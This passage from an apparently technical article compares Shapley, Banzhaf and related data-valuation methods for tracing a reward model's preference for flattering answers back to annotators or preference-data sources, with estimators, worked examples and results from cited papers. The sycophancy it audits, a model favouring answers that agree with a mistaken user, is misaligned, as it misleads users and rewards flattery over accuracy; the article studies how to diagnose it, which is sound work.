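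If the two variances are equal, $t^*$ is one half and the result is the ordinary Banzhaf value. If $v_{\text{in}}$ is 1.5, $v_{\text{out}}$ is 0.5 and $c$ is zero, larger coalitions are noisier and $t^*$ is 0.25, which gives more weight to smaller coalitions. The opposite seems more likely for reward models, since a model trained on few comparisons should vary more between runs, and this would favour a $t^*$ above one half. A developer could check by retraining a few small and a few large coalitions several times each and comparing how much the results vary.

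Li and Yu also tested ranking consistency on 20 classification datasets with ten seeds, mostly with simple logistic regression models and 1,000 training examples. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.97 for Banzhaf and from 0.002 to 0.33 for Shapley, which supports Wang and Jia's main finding on a wider set of data. But on 19 of the 20 datasets, an inclusion probability other than one half did better, and the best probability ranged from 0 to 0.85. Li and Yu picked the best probability from 21 candidates after seeing the results, so the figures for the best weighted values are somewhat optimistic.

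### Finding the wrong labels

Even a perfectly stable ranking can fail to show which labels are wrong. To test this, Wang and Jia changed 10% of the labels at random in 13 datasets, ranked the training examples by value and marked the lowest 10% as suspect. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of marked examples that have wrong labels with the share of wrongly labeled examples that the method marks. The two shares are equal here because the method marks as many examples as there are wrong labels. Marking examples at random would score about 0.10.

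| Dataset | Banzhaf | Shapley | Beta(4,1) | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.193 | 0.135 | – | 0.165 |
| FMNIST | 0.156 | 0.135 | – | 0.164 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.152 | – | 0.086 |
| Click | 0.206 | 0.116 | – | 0.096 |
| Fraud | 0.470 | 0.650 | 0.590 | 0.157 |
| Creditcard | 0.270 | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.113 |
| Vehicle | 0.450 | 0.410 | 0.420 | 0.123 |
| Apsfail | 0.490 | 0.470 | 0.420 | 0.096 |
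| Phoneme | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.236 | 0.115 |
| Wind | 0.360 | 0.570 | 0.520 | 0.073 |
| Pol | 0.470 | 0.440 | 0.400 | 0.097 |
| CPU | 0.350 | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.107 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.422 | 0.512 | 0.471 | 0.153 |

The dashes mark datasets too large for a stable calculation of Beta Shapley values. Wang and Jia also tried three other versions of Beta Shapley, none of which came first on any dataset.

Banzhaf has the highest score on six of the 13 datasets. On CIFAR-10, about 44 of the 200 labels it flagged were wrong, compared with 30 for Shapley and 20 expected by chance. But Shapley scores clearly higher than Banzhaf on Fraud, Wind and 2DPlanes. Wang and Jia conclude that Banzhaf has the best overall performance, but its average score across all 13 datasets is 0.33, slightly below Shapley's 0.35.

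Banzhaf beats Shapley on all three image datasets, which have 2,000 examples each. Shapley clearly wins only on tabular datasets, some with as few as 200 rows. This difference may come more from estimation than from the values themselves. Wang and Jia allowed 100,000 samples per method, which gives the Shapley estimate about ten times as much information on each example in a dataset of 200 as in one of 2,000.

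Li and Yu ran a similar test with 20% wrong labels, so chance performance is 0.20. Banzhaf beat Shapley on 18 of their 20 datasets and tied on one. The best inclusion probability was 0.05 on 13 of the datasets, which means training on about 50 examples out of 1,000. A wrong label probably has a more visible effect when the training set contains few correct ones. On the 2dplanes dataset, a probability of 0.80 gave the most consistent rankings but 0.05 gave the best detection, so an investigator who chose a method only for its stability would have missed many of the wrong labels.

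Wrong labels can also distort the values of correct ones. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, give a small example with points on a plane and a classifier that takes a vote among the five nearest training points. When they added randomly labelled points in a far corner, the total Shapley value of the original points fell by more than 25%, while their Banzhaf values didn't change and the added points had Banzhaf values of zero. A distant point can be among the five nearest only when the coalition contains very few other points, and Shapley gives such small coalitions a lot of weight. If a developer paid annotators by Shapley value, random labels could shift money away from careful annotators in the same way.

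How much of this carries over to preferences depends on the kind of error. A reversed preference label is much like a wrong label in a two-class dataset, so similar methods should detect an annotator who clicks at random, provided the developer has trusted comparisons on which to measure accuracy. Errors from a shared taste for flattery differ because they are consistent with one another, whereas Wang and Jia's wrong labels were scattered at random. If the test labels came from the same pool of annotators, the careful annotator C would appear to be the one making mistakes.

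### Estimating the values from a sample of coalitions

The usual way to estimate Shapley values is permutation sampling, which averages over a random sample of the orders in which annotators could join rather than all of them. For each sampled order, the developer trains a model on the first annotator's labels, then on the first two annotators' labels, and so on, and records the change in utility at each step. Each order takes one training run per annotator and gives one change in utility for each annotator.

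*Fast-DataShapley* (2025), which proposes a neural model for estimating data values, describes a common shortcut in which the developer stops partway through an order once the changes in utility become negligible, and gives every remaining annotator a zero. This saves a lot of training but is risky when annotators overlap. In the order A, B, C, annotator B adds nothing, so a developer who stopped there would give C a zero instead of −8.

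The simplest method for estimating Banzhaf values handles one annotator at a time. To estimate annotator A's value, the developer flips a coin for each of the other annotators to form a coalition, trains once with A's labels and once without them, and records the difference. The average difference over many pairs of runs is the estimate. The method's weakness is that each pair provides information only about A.

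Wang and Jia's "maximum sample reuse" removes this weakness:

1. Flip a fair coin for every annotator, including A, to form a coalition.
2. Train one model on that coalition and measure its utility.
3. Repeat until there are $m$ runs.
4. For each annotator, subtract the average utility of the runs without their labels from the average utility of the runs with them.

Every run now counts towards every annotator's value. If the sample contains each of the eight coalitions in the example once, the result is exact. The four utilities with A (20, 20, 12 and 12) average 16, and the four without A (0, 20, −4 and 12) average 7. A's value is therefore 16 − 7 = 9, the same Banzhaf value as before. For C, the averages are 8 with C and 15 without, so C's value is −7.

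The table shows, up to constant factors, how many training runs are needed to keep the error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The two Banzhaf rows are Wang and Jia's results, and the same argument gives the permutation sampling row.

| Estimator | Every single value within ε | Combined error of all values within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling (Shapley) | $(n/\varepsilon^2)\log(n/\delta)$ | $(n^2/\varepsilon^2)\log(n/\delta)$ |
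| One annotator at a time (Banzhaf) | $(n/\varepsilon^2)\log(n/\delta)$ | $(n^2/\varepsilon^2)\log(n/\delta)$ |
| Maximum sample reuse (Banzhaf) | $(1/\varepsilon^2)\log(n/\delta)$ | $(n/\varepsilon^2)\log(n/\delta)$ |

Sample reuse therefore saves a factor of $n$. Wang and Jia show that it doesn't work in this simple form for Shapley values, because no single way of drawing coalitions makes the two plain averages estimate the right quantities. Li and Yu extend sample reuse to weighted Banzhaf values by replacing the fair coin with a biased one. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* describes a version for every semivalue, which multiplies each utility by a correction factor before averaging.

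### How many runs are enough

The formal guarantees are too conservative for planning. Wang and Jia's proof requires $(32/\varepsilon^2)\ln(5n/\delta)$ runs when the utility lies between 0 and 1. With thirty annotators, keeping the error to at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence would require about 102,000 reward models.

An approximate standard error is more useful. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of $s$, both among the runs with an annotator's labels and among those without. About $m/2$ runs fall in each group, so each average has a variance of $s^2/(m/2)=2s^2/m$. The variances of the two averages add up, which gives

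$$\text{standard error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{m}+\frac{2s^2}{m}}=\frac{2s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If $s$ is 7 points, 200 runs give a standard error of about 1 point for every annotator, regardless of the number of annotators. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

The spread $s$ arises because coalitions differ in true utility and because the measured utility of the same coalition varies from seed to seed. Retraining each coalition several times reduces only the variation between seeds, and it leaves fewer distinct coalitions for the same number of runs. It is therefore more efficient to train most coalitions once, each with a new seed, and to repeat only a handful to measure the seed noise.

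The same arithmetic helps explain the CIFAR-10 result. With 2,000 images, 50,000 coalitions make only 25 complete orders, so each Shapley value was an average of 25 differences between two noisy utilities. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise from the seed, each value has an error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/25}$, or 0.28σ. Sample reuse uses all 50,000 runs to estimate every image's Banzhaf value, which reduces the error to $2\sigma/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or 0.009σ, about thirty times less. So the gap between 0.038 and 0.856 is at least partly due to the estimators. The developer still benefits from choosing the Banzhaf value, because it is the one that allows the efficient estimator.

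Handling one member at a time is sometimes better than sample reuse, though. In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) compared estimators on eight datasets where they could compute the exact values. Handling one member at a time gave a lower median error than sample reuse on all eight. On Adult, a table of census data, its relative squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.048 for sample reuse. The members in these tests were the inputs to an already trained model, so there was no seed noise, and adding one input often changed the output far less than the outputs varied between coalitions. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the utilities, handling one member at a time became the worst method at every noise level.

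Estimating one annotator's value at a time with $m$ runs in total leaves $m/(2n)$ differences for each of the $n$ annotators. If the differences have standard deviation $d$, the standard error is $d\sqrt{2n/m}$. This is below the $2s/\sqrt{m}$ of sample reuse only if $d$ is less than $s\sqrt{2/n}$, which is $0.26s$ for thirty annotators. Each difference contains the seed noise of two separate runs, so $d$ is at least $1.41\sigma$. For thirty annotators, sample reuse is therefore better unless $\sigma$ is less than about a fifth of $s$.

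### Approximations that need fewer runs

*Kernel Banzhaf* estimates Banzhaf values more accurately from the same runs by fitting a linear regression. Each run is one row of data, with +½ for every annotator in the coalition, −½ for every annotator outside it, and the utility as the outcome. If the data include all $2^n$ coalitions, the regression coefficients are exactly the Banzhaf values. The developer samples coalitions at random and, for each one, adds its complement, the annotators it left out. This pairing cancels any constant added to all the utilities. On Adult, the method reduced the relative squared error to 0.0006.

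Its accuracy depends on how close the annotators' effects are to additive. With enough runs, the squared error is at most εγ times the sum of the squared true values, and the number of runs needed grows only slightly faster than the number of annotators. γ compares what the linear fit misses with what it captures. In the three-annotator example, γ is 2.9, mostly because the average utility is 11.5. Subtracting 11.5 from every utility first lowers γ to 0.4 without changing any annotator's value. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the median γ was around 100.

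*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators* extends the idea to every semivalue and to more flexible models. It fits a simple model, such as a set of decision trees, to the measured utilities, computes that model's values exactly, and then uses sample reuse to estimate what the model missed. For Shapley values, the average error was up to 3.4 times lower than with the best earlier method. However, the version with decision trees performs poorly when there are no more than about five runs per member. For thirty annotators, that limit is about 150 reward models, which may be all a developer can afford.

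Another approach replaces the neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose Shapley values are quick to compute exactly. The original algorithm was practical only when every neighbour's vote counted equally. *Efficient Data Valuation for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, by Wang and Jia, addresses the case where closer neighbours count for more. Zhang and colleagues address the same case for Banzhaf values. They count the coalitions in which adding a point would change the outcome of the vote, without listing them. With equal votes, this takes time proportional to $nk^2$ for $n$ training points and $k$ neighbours.

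Nearest-neighbour classifiers don't depend on a seed, so utility noise disappears. But the values then describe the nearest-neighbour classifier, which may have learned different patterns than the reward model did. To apply the method to preferences, a developer would also have to represent each comparison as a point, perhaps by subtracting one answer's numerical representation from the other's.

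Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by dividing up the credit while the model trains. Each training step uses a small batch of examples and changes the model only slightly, so the resulting change in the loss on a target set is close to a simple sum. The amount by which example $z$ reduces the target loss at step $t$ is approximately

$$\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,z_{\text{target}})\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z)$$

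Here $\eta_t$ is the step size, $w_t$ are the model's current weights, and the two gradients measure how each loss responds to small changes in those weights. The product is positive if the update from $z$ also lowers the target loss. Adding these amounts over the whole run gives the example's value. A second version includes interactions between pairs of examples in the same batch, so that near-copies share the credit.

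The choice between Shapley and Banzhaf hardly matters here. When effects add up, an example contributes the same amount to every coalition, so all semivalues agree, including leave-one-out. When pairs of examples interact, Shapley and Banzhaf still agree, because under both, any other example is present half the time. But the method only divides credit within each training step. If annotator A's labels have already trained the model to score flattery highly, similar labels from annotator B have less effect later, and B gets less credit only because of the order.

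The simpler version takes about as long as ordinary training, and the version with interactions takes about twice as long. Wang and colleagues tested both on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. About 16% of the training texts were harmful by the second version's measure. After they removed these, the model needed around 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. The values apply only to that one trained model, which suits an audit of a deployed reward model, although another seed would give different values. The calculation is exact only for plain stochastic gradient descent, while most developers train with variants such as Adam. The developer also needs the target set before training starts. If someone discovers the flattery later, Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the values from saved intermediate versions of the model.

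An annotator's comparisons are only a sample of what that person would have labelled, and none of these methods accounts for this randomness. Another batch from the same person might get quite a different value. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, treat each contributor's data as a random draw and estimate both the average Shapley value and its variance. For annotators, this variance would show whether a high value reflects the person's habits or just the prompts they happened to get.

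None of these studies tested its method on a reward model. The closest work on preference data is *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, but it traces language models' behaviour back to their data and uses reward models only to score answers. Its experiments report only Shapley values, so Banzhaf's advantage under utility noise remains untested on preference data.

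## Shapley values for nine sources of preference data

Nine sources of comparisons form 2⁹ = 512 coalitions. The empty one is the starting model, so an exact Shapley calculation would normally take 511 training runs. In *Data Valuation for LLM Fine-Tuning* (December 2025, later retitled *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*), Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann train only nine models, one per source, and reconstruct the other 502 models' preferences by addition. This requires direct alignment, a family of training methods that don't use a separate reward model.

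### A language model as its own reward model

Ordinary RLHF includes a penalty for letting the language model drift too far from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. If $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible language model gives answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

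where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this known result around to express the reward in terms of the language model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The remaining term is the implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the trained model is to give an answer than the reference model. If training doubles the probability of a flattering answer and halves that of the correct one, the difference in implicit reward shifts by β ln 4 in favour of the flattering answer, or 0.14 when β is 0.1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly on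 the comparisons.

DPO runs into trouble when all the labels on a pair agree. The Bradley–Terry loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best gap is infinite, as *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses a squared error instead:

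$$\text{loss}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}$$

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that every label now pulls towards the same finite target, whether the preference was strong or weak. With β at 0.1 the target is a gap of 5, which means multiplying the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's by e⁵, or about 148. Conflicting labels pull in opposite directions, so if 80% of them favour answer A, the best gap in A's favour is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.

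### Why the changes add up

Both losses depend on the language model only through its change from the reference model. So if the model is flexible enough, the best change for a given source is the same whichever reference model training starts from. Let $f_i(x,y)$ be the change that source $i$ makes to the log-probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, ignoring any constant shared by all answers to that prompt.

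Now suppose the developer trains on the sources one after another, using the result of each stage as the reference model for the next. The first stage adds $f_1$ to the log-probabilities, the second adds $f_2$, and so on. The total is the same in any order. A model $\pi_i$ trained on source $i$ alone reveals $f_i$, because $f_i$ is the difference between its log-probabilities and those of the starting model $\pi_0$. The score of an answer under coalition $S$ is therefore

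$$\text{score}_S(x,y)=\sum_{i\in S}f_i(x,y)+\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

This differs from the coalition model's true log-probability only by a constant for each prompt, so it ranks any fixed list of answers correctly. The proof by Tamine and colleagues assumes that every stage reaches its exact optimum, which doesn't happen in real training.

This example reuses the prompt about the Great Wall, with three possible answers. A agrees with the user's mistake, B corrects it bluntly, and C corrects it after a kind word. Source 1 is a user-feedback channel, and source 2 is a set of expert labels. The log-probabilities are invented.

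| Answer | Starting model | Source 1 alone | Source 2 alone | Both, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −36 | −44 | −40 |
| B | −41 | −44 | −36 | −39 |
| C | −43 | −40 | −39 | −36 |

Source 1 raises C by 3 and source 2 raises it by 4, so its rebuilt score is −43 + 3 + 4 = −36. C has the highest score when the two sources are combined, although the starting model and source 1 favour A and source 2 favours B.

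Suppose an outside scorer rates flattery at 10 for answer A, 0 for B and 4 for C, and each coalition's utility is the rating of its top answer. The utilities are 10 with no sources, 10 with source 1, 0 with source 2 and 4 with both. Source 1 contributes 0 when added first and 4 when added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. Source 2 contributes −10 when added first and −6 when added second, so its Shapley value is −8. This calculation took two fine-tuned models instead of three.

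The scores are additive but the utilities aren't, because the top answer can change abruptly. An investigator could avoid the coalitions by using the average log-probability gap between the flattering answer and the correct one as the utility. That utility would be additive, so every semivalue would give each source the change it makes when trained alone. Between A and B, that is +7 for source 1 and −9 for source 2. This simpler measure may well be enough for tracing sycophancy on a target set of answer pairs.

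### Choosing among sixteen fixed answers

Tamine and colleagues took 512 held-out prompts and had the starting model write 16 answers to each. They computed the log-probability of all 8,192 answers under the starting model and the nine single-source models, and had outside reward models score the same answers. They then needed only arithmetic to evaluate each of the 512 coalitions of sources. For each coalition, they added up its sources' changes in log-probability from the starting model, picked the answer with the highest total for each prompt, and averaged the rewards of those answers.

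Earlier versions of the paper generated new text from each coalition by adding the models' log-probabilities one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The current version explains that this gives the wrong distribution because the correct probability of the next token depends on all the ways the answer could continue from it. Combining the models token by token leaves that out.

Fixed answers avoid the error but limit what an audit can find. A coalition's preference for flattery would show up only if at least one of the starting model's sixteen answers was flattering. The answers are also at most 64 tokens, roughly fifty words, so a preference for long answers would hardly show.

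### The test on UltraFeedback

The nine sources are parts of UltraFeedback, divided by where the prompts came from: Evol-Instruct, FalseQA, TruthfulQA, ShareGPT, UltraChat and four parts of the FLAN task collection. For each prompt, the highest-rated answer counts as chosen and the lowest-rated as rejected. A language model produced all the ratings, so the sources differ in their prompts and answers but not in who judged them, and they poorly represent annotators with conflicting tastes.

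The four starting models were SmolLM with 135 million parameters, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, and Phi-3.5-mini, all very small by current standards. Tamine and colleagues used IPO to train each model on a coalition of three sources, a coalition of six that included those three, and all nine. For each coalition, they trained on the sources in three different orders. At each stage, they kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out comparisons from the source being used.

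To compare two models, they computed the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers for 512 held-out comparisons and averaged the absolute differences between the models' gaps. They applied this distance to three things:

- the same coalition trained in two different orders, which should match if order is irrelevant
- a trained coalition and its reconstruction from single-source models
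- the same coalition trained in the same order with different random seeds, as a baseline

Order and reconstruction errors both stayed within twice the variation between seeds. This is a good result, because the single-source models themselves vary randomly, so even a perfect theory would leave errors about as large as the variation between seeds. A repeat with DPO on the two smallest models gave similar results.

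But seed variation is a lenient standard if training changes the model only a little. An earlier version of the paper used a stricter one. For five pairs of sources trained with DPO, it divided the effect of reversing their order by the effect of training. On next-token probabilities, this ratio averaged 1% for SmolLM but 51% for Qwen2.5, where the worst pair reached 62%. On the average gap between chosen and rejected answers, Qwen2.5's ratio was only 15%. Those runs didn't select the best intermediate version at each stage, so the current procedure may be less sensitive to order.

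The experiment also tested only one coalition of each size, and it compared log-probability gaps, not final Shapley values. A small-scale direct check would take little compute. Four sources have only 15 non-empty coalitions, so someone could train SmolLM on each one and see whether the real and rebuilt Shapley values agree.

### The values the sources received

Tamine and colleagues calculated Shapley values under three outside reward models: a Skywork model (0.6 billion parameters), a GRM model (3 billion) and UltraRM (13 billion). They put the three on a common scale, so a value of 0.1 means the source raises the average reward by a tenth of a standard deviation. Under UltraRM, the values for ShareGPT and UltraChat differ clearly from those of the other sources.

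Shapley values look less stable across the two earlier versions, both of which used SmolLM and measured helpfulness and harmlessness. With four sources, Evol-Instruct had the worst value for harmlessness, while ShareGPT's was slightly positive. With nine, ShareGPT had the worst harmlessness value and Evol-Instruct was among the three best. Adding five sources can legitimately change Shapley values, and the versions also differed in training settings and test prompts, so the cause of the change is unclear. Still, a developer who acted on the four-source result would have dropped Evol-Instruct and kept ShareGPT.

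The nine-source version also tested whether the values could guide data selection. A model trained on the three sources with the best harmlessness values scored 0.363 for harmlessness, compared with an average of 0.346 for three random sets of three sources. Choosing by helpfulness raised the helpfulness score from −0.402 to −0.382. Both scores improved, but each by less than 1.5 standard deviations of the random sets' scores.

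These values contain seed noise even though the Shapley formula is exact. Each source has only one trained model, so an unlucky run for ShareGPT affects all 256 coalitions that contain it, and averaging over coalitions can't remove that shared error. Training each single-source model with three seeds would take 27 runs, still far fewer than the 511 needed to train a model for every coalition, and would show which differences between sources are larger than the noise.

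### Sequential training counts a duplicate twice

Developers usually train on all their comparisons together, which is called pooled training. Pooled training can give a different model from sequential training, even at the exact optimum.

Suppose 80% of a source's labels favour answer A over answer B, and an exact copy of the source is added. Pooling the data leaves the share at 80%, so the optimum doesn't move. In sequential training, training on the copy repeats the original change. Under DPO, the odds on A implied by the reward gap rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%. Under IPO with β = 0.1, the gap rises from 3 to 6, whereas pooled training would stop at 5 even if every label favoured A.

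Sequential training also ignores the size of a source once training on that source reaches the optimum. For example, one source might have 10,000 labels, 80% of which favour a correct answer over a flattering one, while another has 100 labels on the same pair, 80% of which favour the flattering one. The two sources cancel out exactly if the model trains on them in sequence. If they are pooled, 79% of the labels favour the correct answer, and the small source barely matters.

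Under exact sequential training, the redundant annotators A and B from the earlier example would each change the scores by the full amount, so their shared taste would count twice in the attribution.

Tamine and colleagues compared the two procedures on SmolLM with IPO. The distances below are average differences in the log-probability gap, and the last column is the share of held-out pairs on which the two models prefer different answers.

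| Sources | Sequential vs pooled | Between seeds | Ratio | Opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 3.0% |

The difference is modest, though it grows with the number of sources. The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows, IPO trains a model toward the reference model's log-probability gap between the two answers plus a fixed margin, so even perfect training leaves a pair in the wrong order if the reference model favors the rejected answer by more than that margin. The margin here is 5, but the log-probabilities of whole answers can easily differ by dozens, especially when one answer is much longer. Two models may agree on 97% of pairs mainly because they started from the same model, and the comparison includes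 no figure for that model before training.

Two other factors likely contribute to the closeness. UltraFeedback's sources have mostly different prompts, so sequential training has less overlap to count twice. And if training stops well short of the optimum, each comparison changes the model only slightly, and these small changes add up to roughly the same total whether the comparisons are mixed or in sequence. The two procedures could differ more if annotators label similar material or training runs longer.

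The values also describe a language model trained by direct alignment, not a separately trained reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the language model's implicit reward can represent any set of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can, so the two have equivalent optima on the same pooled data. Trained networks may still generalise differently from the same comparisons, and a developer normally trains a reward model on pooled data. A high value for a source is a reason to suspect that it caused a reward model's flattery, but the developer would have to retrain the reward model without that source to find out.

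### From nine sources to hundreds of annotators

Computing time wouldn't be the main obstacle. If 300 annotators each made 67 comparisons (the median in Community Alignment), the single-annotator runs would process 20,100 comparisons in total, the same number as one pooled run. Storage would be manageable if the developer trained small add-on modules instead of full copies of the model, as in the first version of the method. The developer would have to sample coalitions, but each one would require only some additions.

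Sixty-seven comparisons provide very little information about how a person would judge other answers. The proof assumes enough data to determine the best change for every answer. An annotator usually labels a pair once, so under DPO the best gap on each pair is infinite, and the result depends on when training stops. IPO gives a finite gap but treats hesitant and firm preferences alike. The model has to extrapolate for all other prompts.

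The errors also add up. If each annotator's model has an independent error of 1 in the score gap between two answers, the error is 3 for a coalition of nine but about 12 for a coalition of 150. A preference for flattery shared by most annotators would still be visible because it grows in proportion to their number, but one person's unusual taste would probably be too small to distinguish from the error.

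Adding full-strength changes also makes less sense as the number of annotators grows. If 300 people label the same pairs and each person's labels produce an IPO gap of 3 in favour of A, pooled training averages these gaps and gives 3. Exact sequential training adds them and gives 900, so the reconstructed model would be unlike any model a developer would deploy.

Grouping the annotators first is more realistic. A developer could sort the 300 into about ten groups and train one model per group, each on about 2,000 comparisons. The groups could be based, for example, on the instructions annotators received or on how they label a shared set of test pairs. This wouldn't identify an individual, but it could narrow the search to about thirty people whose labels are worth reading.

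## How the choice of utility changes who is held responsible

The calculations for annotators A, B and C all used one utility, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the flattering answer higher. Another auditor could measure the same behavior differently and blame different people. Diehl and Wilson looked for choices that the training task leaves open, where an analyst could defend either option, and found three that can shift a lot of credit between contributors.

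### Models trained on very few labels

The first choice is how to score a coalition too small to train a sensible model. Diehl and Wilson give the example of a linear regression with 100 input variables and 1,000 records. The regression has no unique solution on a coalition of 80 records. The analyst could switch to a method that works with little data, or score the coalition no higher than an empty one.

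An auditor of a reward model has the same problem with a coalition of one annotator, who may have labelled only 67 pairs. Suppose the auditor decides that a meaningful reward model can't be trained on one person's labels, so they give every one-annotator coalition the starting model's utility, 0, and leave the other utilities unchanged.

| Method | Rule for one annotator alone | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
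| Shapley | train and measure | 9.33 | 9.33 | −6.67 |
| Shapley | use the starting model | 5.33 | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| Banzhaf | train and measure | 9 | 9 | −7 |
| Banzhaf | use the starting model | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | either | 0 | 0 | −8 |

C, the careful annotator, now appears to cause flattery. Adding C's labels to A's actually lowers the utility from 20 to 12, but the new rule counts A alone as 0, so C seems to raise it from 0 to 12. Leave-one-out scores don't change because they never use a coalition of one here. Banzhaf does badly only because there are so few annotators; with hundreds, tiny coalitions would get almost no weight.

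### Percentages, log-odds and margins

The second choice is the scale of the score, which can affect semivalues because they are averages of differences in score. For example, taking the square root of mean squared error changes the size of the differences between models but never changes which of two models is better. Similarly, an auditor who measures sycophancy as a win rate could report it in percent or as log-odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses.

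This can reverse a ranking. Take three new annotators, $i$, $j$ and $k$, with these invented win rates for the flattering answer:

| Other labels used | With $i$ | With $j$ | $i$'s lead in points | $i$'s lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | 55% | +5 | +0.20 |
| $k$'s | 90% | 94% | −4 | −0.55 |

With three annotators, Shapley and Banzhaf both give the two rows equal weight. $i$ leads by 0.5 percentage points, but $j$ leads by 0.17 in log-odds, because log-odds stretch differences near 100%. This reversal, like a disagreement between Shapley and Banzhaf, is possible only because $i$ leads in one row and $j$ in the other.

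Applying an increasing transformation to the utility never changes leave-one-out rankings. The utility with all the labels is the same for everyone, so the ranking depends only on the order of the utilities after each removal. Here, removing $i$ leaves 94% and removing $j$ leaves 90%. The transformation keeps the first above the second, so $j$ always ranks higher, and only the sizes of the leave-one-out values change.

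Switching from a win rate to an average score margin is a bigger change. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses such a margin, the mean difference in rating between identical content the user approves of and disapproves of. Suppose one reward model scores the flattering answer higher by 0.1 in six of ten pairs and the correct answer higher by 1.0 in the other four. A second scores the flattering answer higher by 2.0 in four pairs and the correct answer higher by 0.2 in the other six. The first is more sycophantic by win rate (60% to 40%), but the second is more sycophantic by average margin (+0.68 to −0.34). Because the models change order, leave-one-out rankings of annotators can change too.

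Both measures are defensible. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, which favours the win rate. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a language model can improve very slowly when the reward model scores the language model's answers almost equally, so the margins between scores also affect later training.

Two rates can give different impressions of sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreeable answers about as often as people did, but often differed from the human majority on individual pairs. An auditor who saw only the first rate could conclude that the models had simply learned a human preference for agreement.

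### The cost of two kinds of error

A reward model can favour an agreeing answer when the user is wrong, or reject one when the user is right. Diehl and Wilson's third ambiguity is how much one kind of error should count against the other. They use a measure called net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit}=T-\frac{p}{1-p}\,F$$

For sycophancy, $T$ could be the share of correct agreeing answers that the reward model prefers, and $F$ the share of wrong agreeing answers that it prefers. The number $p$ sets the penalty on $F$. Diehl and Wilson vary $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6, which raises the weight on $F$ from 1 to 1.5.

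Suppose an annotator's labels make the model more favourable to agreement in general, with a Shapley value of 5 points on $T$ and 4 on $F$. Because semivalues are linear, the annotator's overall value is 5 − 4 = +1 at one end of the range and 5 − 6 = −1 at the other, so two auditors using these weightings would disagree about whether the same labels helped or harmed the model.

### How far the values moved

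Diehl and Wilson tested the three choices on five small prediction tasks, none of which used preference data. They scaled the Shapley values so that the average contributor's value was 1. In the credit dataset, changing the rule for coalitions smaller than a tenth of the data could move the median contributor's scaled value by about 5, and some contributors' by up to 15.

These numbers are multiples of the average value, so they look larger when positive and negative values nearly cancel and the average is small. In the example with A, B and C, the average is 4 points, so C's 8-point change, from −6.67 to 1.33, is twice the average. Diehl and Wilson also estimated the values from sampled coalitions, so sampling error could account for part of the ranges.

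The choice of utility had a smaller effect on data filtering. Across all the datasets and all three choices, it determined whether 2–5% of data points survived a filter that drops the lowest 10%. If the points were 1,000 annotators, the filter would drop 100, and the choice of utility would determine whether 20 to 50 people were kept or dropped.

Decisions made before training can have similar effects. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) deleted some entries from nine data tables and filled or removed the gaps with twelve standard methods. The choice of method changed the rankings of data points under leave-one-out, Banzhaf and two approximations of Shapley. In one case, two methods gave rankings with a Kendall correlation of 0.32, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. One of those methods deleted every column with a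 gap, which is a substantial change to the data. For preference data, comparable decisions include whether to drop near-ties and whether to keep the strength of each preference.

### Choosing a utility to favour a group

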